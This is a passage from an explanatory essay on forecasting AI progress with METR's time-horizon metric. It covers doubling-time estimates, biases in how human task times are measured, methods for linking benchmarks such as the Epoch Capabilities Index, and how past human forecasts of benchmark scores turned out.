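| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

These are averages over tasks. Among the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster.

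METR forecasts by plotting the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fitting *h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*d*/*T*), where *h*₀ is the horizon *h* at a starting date, *d* is the time since then and *T* is the doubling time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that *T* had been about seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR prefers this exponential to a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown to fit, small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

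### Which tasks to include

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each fix would take. They found a doubling time of under three months, less than half the doubling time on METR's own tasks.

One possible reason is that the annotators underestimated how long the easier problems take. Suppose the best model's true horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year, which is two doublings of six months each. If annotators label the 1-hour problems as 15-minute ones but get the 4-hour problems right, the horizon appears to rise from 15 minutes to 4 hours. That is four doublings of three months each, even though the models' answers are the same.

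Time horizons vary greatly with the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. According to METR's notes on the limitations of time horizons (2026), the horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but the horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR found similar exponential trends across domains. If horizons for computer use grow as fast as those for software, computer use would lag behind software by 19 to 24 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or by three to four years with a doubling time of seven months.

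*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to another set of machine-learning tasks. The growth rate is similar to METR's, but the horizons are several times longer.

| | METR's tasks (revised set) | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 38 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 4.3 months | 4.8 months |

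A forecast that AI will soon complete "day-long tasks" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the tasks. In some sets of tasks, length may not predict success. METR mentions in its notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly reflect the hours of work, and METR doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

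### How long a task takes a person

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. It estimates that using the ordinary mean would make these averages about 25% longer. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Counting a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would also lengthen the measured times. METR's testers start without any background on a project, so someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

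These choices matter much more for the horizons than for the doubling time. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the line on a logarithmic plot moves without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different treatments of the human data. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

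An error that grows with task length is more serious. METR's revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the rest are estimates. Suppose a horizon appears to rise from 10 minutes to 8 hours in two years, a doubling time of 4.3 months. If the tasks labelled 8 hours really take 4, the doubling time is 5.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test a related bias, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

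Even accurate human completion times may measure difficulty for AI unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

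This may explain part of the faster growth in 2024. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Much of that rise was in the flat region. Over the next nine months, the best horizon rose outside the flat region from about an hour to 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months. The uneven measure therefore can't account for all of the fast growth.

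### Half the time or four times out of five

If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. METR reports that the two trends are very similar, but they can differ over short periods. GPT-5 raised the best 80% horizon by 25%, from 20 to 25 minutes, while its 50% horizon was 49% longer than o3's. The two models came out about four months apart, so a forecaster using only these figures would get a doubling time of about six months from the 50% horizons and about a year from the 80% horizons.

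The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement either, because METR fits only two constants per model. A successor to GPT-5 might do better on long tasks and no worse on short ones. The fit might then give it a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.40, since its success rate would fall more slowly with length. Its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. METR acknowledges this problem in its notes and suggests a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

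Some work requires far more than 80% reliability. By the formula, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about 30 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Running out of long tasks

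Tasks can be arbitrarily long, but any test set has a longest task. METR's original 170 tasks included only 14 that take people eight hours or more. Using that set, METR estimated a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 21 hours. After METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, the estimate rose to 5.3 hours and the interval narrowed to between 2.8 and 12 hours.

A simplified example shows why the intervals are so wide. Suppose two models have horizons of 12 and 24 hours, and β is 0.57 for both. On tasks that take people 16 hours, they should succeed 44% and 58% of the time. If there are 19 such tasks and each model tries each task once, the better model will solve on average fewer than three more than the other. Luck often shifts a single model's result by two tasks. Shorter tasks don't help much to tell the models apart, because both solve most of them.

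In its May 2026 update, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The most recent points, which have the most influence on the extrapolated trend, are therefore also the least certain.

### Seven months or 3.6

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The seven-month figure from 2025 came from other tasks and an earlier period, so the shorter doubling time could reflect faster progress, different tasks or both.

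METR's previous change of tasks, in January 2026, helps to separate the two. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then retested 14 models. Its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) gives doubling times for both versions of the task set.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

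On the original tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 to 109 days, or 3.6 months, when the fit excludes models from before 2024. The original tasks therefore already showed the pace that METR reported in November. Revising the tasks increased the growth rate since 2023 by 26%, while restricting the original data to models since 2024 increased it by 80%. The first row hardly changed, but METR did not retest any models from before 2023, so both fits use the same early points.

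Faster progress therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the doubling times of seven and 3.6 months. The size of the speed-up is less clear, because a fit to two years of data rests on few models. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* used the original tasks and put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

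The new tasks may have affected the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, they would have reached about 68 hours nine months later, but the reported maximum was 27 hours. The February estimate may have been too high, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than older ones of the same length. Combining the old and new results without checking for these problems could make progress look slower than it was.

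The forecast date depends heavily on which of the two rates holds. METR often uses a month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone, and its 2025 trend implied that models would reach it in about 2030. Reaching it from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which would end in September 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling and in mid-2028 at seven. If the true starting level is half as high, each date is one doubling time later.

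Both dates assume constant exponential growth. METR points out in its notes that an AI able to do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the constant that controls this acceleration can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating that constant.

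None of these dates apply to work that is hard to check. METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

### Replacing a test in the middle of a trend

When a forecaster joins an old test to a new one, the simplest method is to shift the new scores until they match the old ones for models that took both. This works only if a given gap between two models has the same size on both tests. Costa's audit checks this by fitting

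*g*(new score) = *a* + *b* × *g*(old score),

where *g* is the chosen scale, such as log-odds. If *b* is 1, a shift is enough. If *b* is larger than 1, the new test stretches the differences between models.

Costa compared seven models' time horizons on METR's original and revised tasks and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a model whose horizon is twice another's on the old tasks would have a horizon 2.3 times the other's on the new ones. A constant doubling time of six months on the old tasks would become five months on the new ones, so a series that switched from the old tasks to the new ones would show progress speeding up at the switch.

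This stretch comes almost entirely from two old models. In METR's January figures, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the five newer models rose by 7% to 55%. A line fitted to all seven models has a slope of 1.26, close to Costa's, but the slope is only 1.03 for the five newer models. Costa also recalculated the slope with one model removed at a time and got values from 1.13 to 1.28. Each of those calculations still included at least one version of GPT-4, so they don't show how much the slope would change if both were removed.

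Costa also linked MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models that had taken both.

| Scale used for both tests | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Raw accuracy | 1.31 |
| Log accuracy | 1.98 |

The slopes differ because the scales stretch different parts of the range. If a harder test lowered every model's log-odds by 1, models that scored 80% and 90% on the old test would score 60% and 77% on the new one. The gap between them would stay the same in log-odds but grow from 10 to 17 percentage points, and from 12.5% to 29% in relative terms. A forecaster who joined these tests by shifting raw scores would see an acceleration that is absent in log-odds.

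The slope of 0.98 only weakly supports using log-odds here, because its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa calculates that with so few models, either comparison would reliably detect only a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models. MMLU-Pro also has more answer options and requires more reasoning, so even a perfect straight line wouldn't show that both tests measure the same ability.

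A second problem is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record are METR's time horizons. An error in METR's tasks or fitting method would affect all 52, so they can't confirm one another.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index links dozens of benchmarks at once. It gives each model a single ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. After correcting scores for guessing and for the highest attainable score, it fits

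ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = α(*C* − *D*),

where *q* is the corrected score. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as enough of them overlap.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, and model B scores 88% on the same test and 12% on a hard one. A much newer model, C, takes only the hard test and scores 88%. If α is 1 for both tests, B is 2 units above A, and C is 4 units above B. The index can compare A with C even though they never took the same test.

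The comparison depends on the slope. If α is 0.5 for the hard test, C is 8 units above B, and the apparent progress between the last two models doubles. We can't tell which slope is right from B's result alone, because estimating a slope requires at least two models with useful scores on both tests. Such models are scarce when developers move to a new benchmark only after saturating the old one. An error in one link also affects every later comparison.

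The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. If developers start training heavily on coding, and most new benchmarks test coding, the index will rise faster than it would with a broader set of tests. The index's units have no meaning outside the benchmarks, so a forecaster has to convert a ten-point gain into another measure to say what it means for actual work.

One such conversion turns index scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google for research work inside the companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecast dates could therefore be far off if someone applied the conversion to real research. The gap doesn't show that the index is wrong, though, since the companies' work is messier than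 METR's tasks.

The index also supported METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and lists progress on the index as part of the evidence. Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

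The choice of models affects how to read that trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with different subsets of Anthropic's models. One version that fitted quite well had a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A forecaster who reads the jump as part of a steady doubling in speed will expect about 23% more progress per year afterwards than one who treats it as a one-off.

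### How people's forecasts turned out

People who forecast benchmark scores can use more than a fitted curve, but their record is mixed. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU in June 2022. The combined forecast was 12.7% for MATH and 57.1% for MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%.

Forecasts for MATH were far too low in both percentage points and log-odds, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the miss. The best score when the contest began was 6.9%, and forecasters expected a gain of about 6 percentage points, but the actual gain was 43. In log-odds, they expected a rise of 0.7 and the actual rise was 2.6. The scoring procedure explains part of the miss. The winning model, Google's Minerva, reached 50.3% by taking a vote among many sampled answers. With one answer per question it scored 33.6%, still well above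 the forecast.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included similar questions in 2022, to be resolved by mid-2025. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave the eventual results probabilities of 9% for MATH and 7% for MMLU, while experts in the field gave 21% and 25%. Both groups also underestimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. That question has a yes-or-no answer, so the flattening of scores near 100% can't have caused the error.

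Not all forecasts have been too low. The survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025 was about right on benchmarks overall, while *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. According to a comment in tdo's thread, the best score was about 64% when the scenario appeared, and the scenario forecast 85% by the end of August. The actual score was about 75%. Faulty questions may have contributed, because a model that failed all 82 problems OpenAI later judged faulty could have scored at most 83.6%. But 75% is well below that limit, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

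Sarma and colleagues consider the shortage of resolved forecasts a major weakness of the field, and even a resolved forecast can be hard to judge if the test has changed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, partly because the model could already solve most of METR's longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to the original prediction, but it comes from a harder set of tasks that did not exist when Cotra made the forecast.
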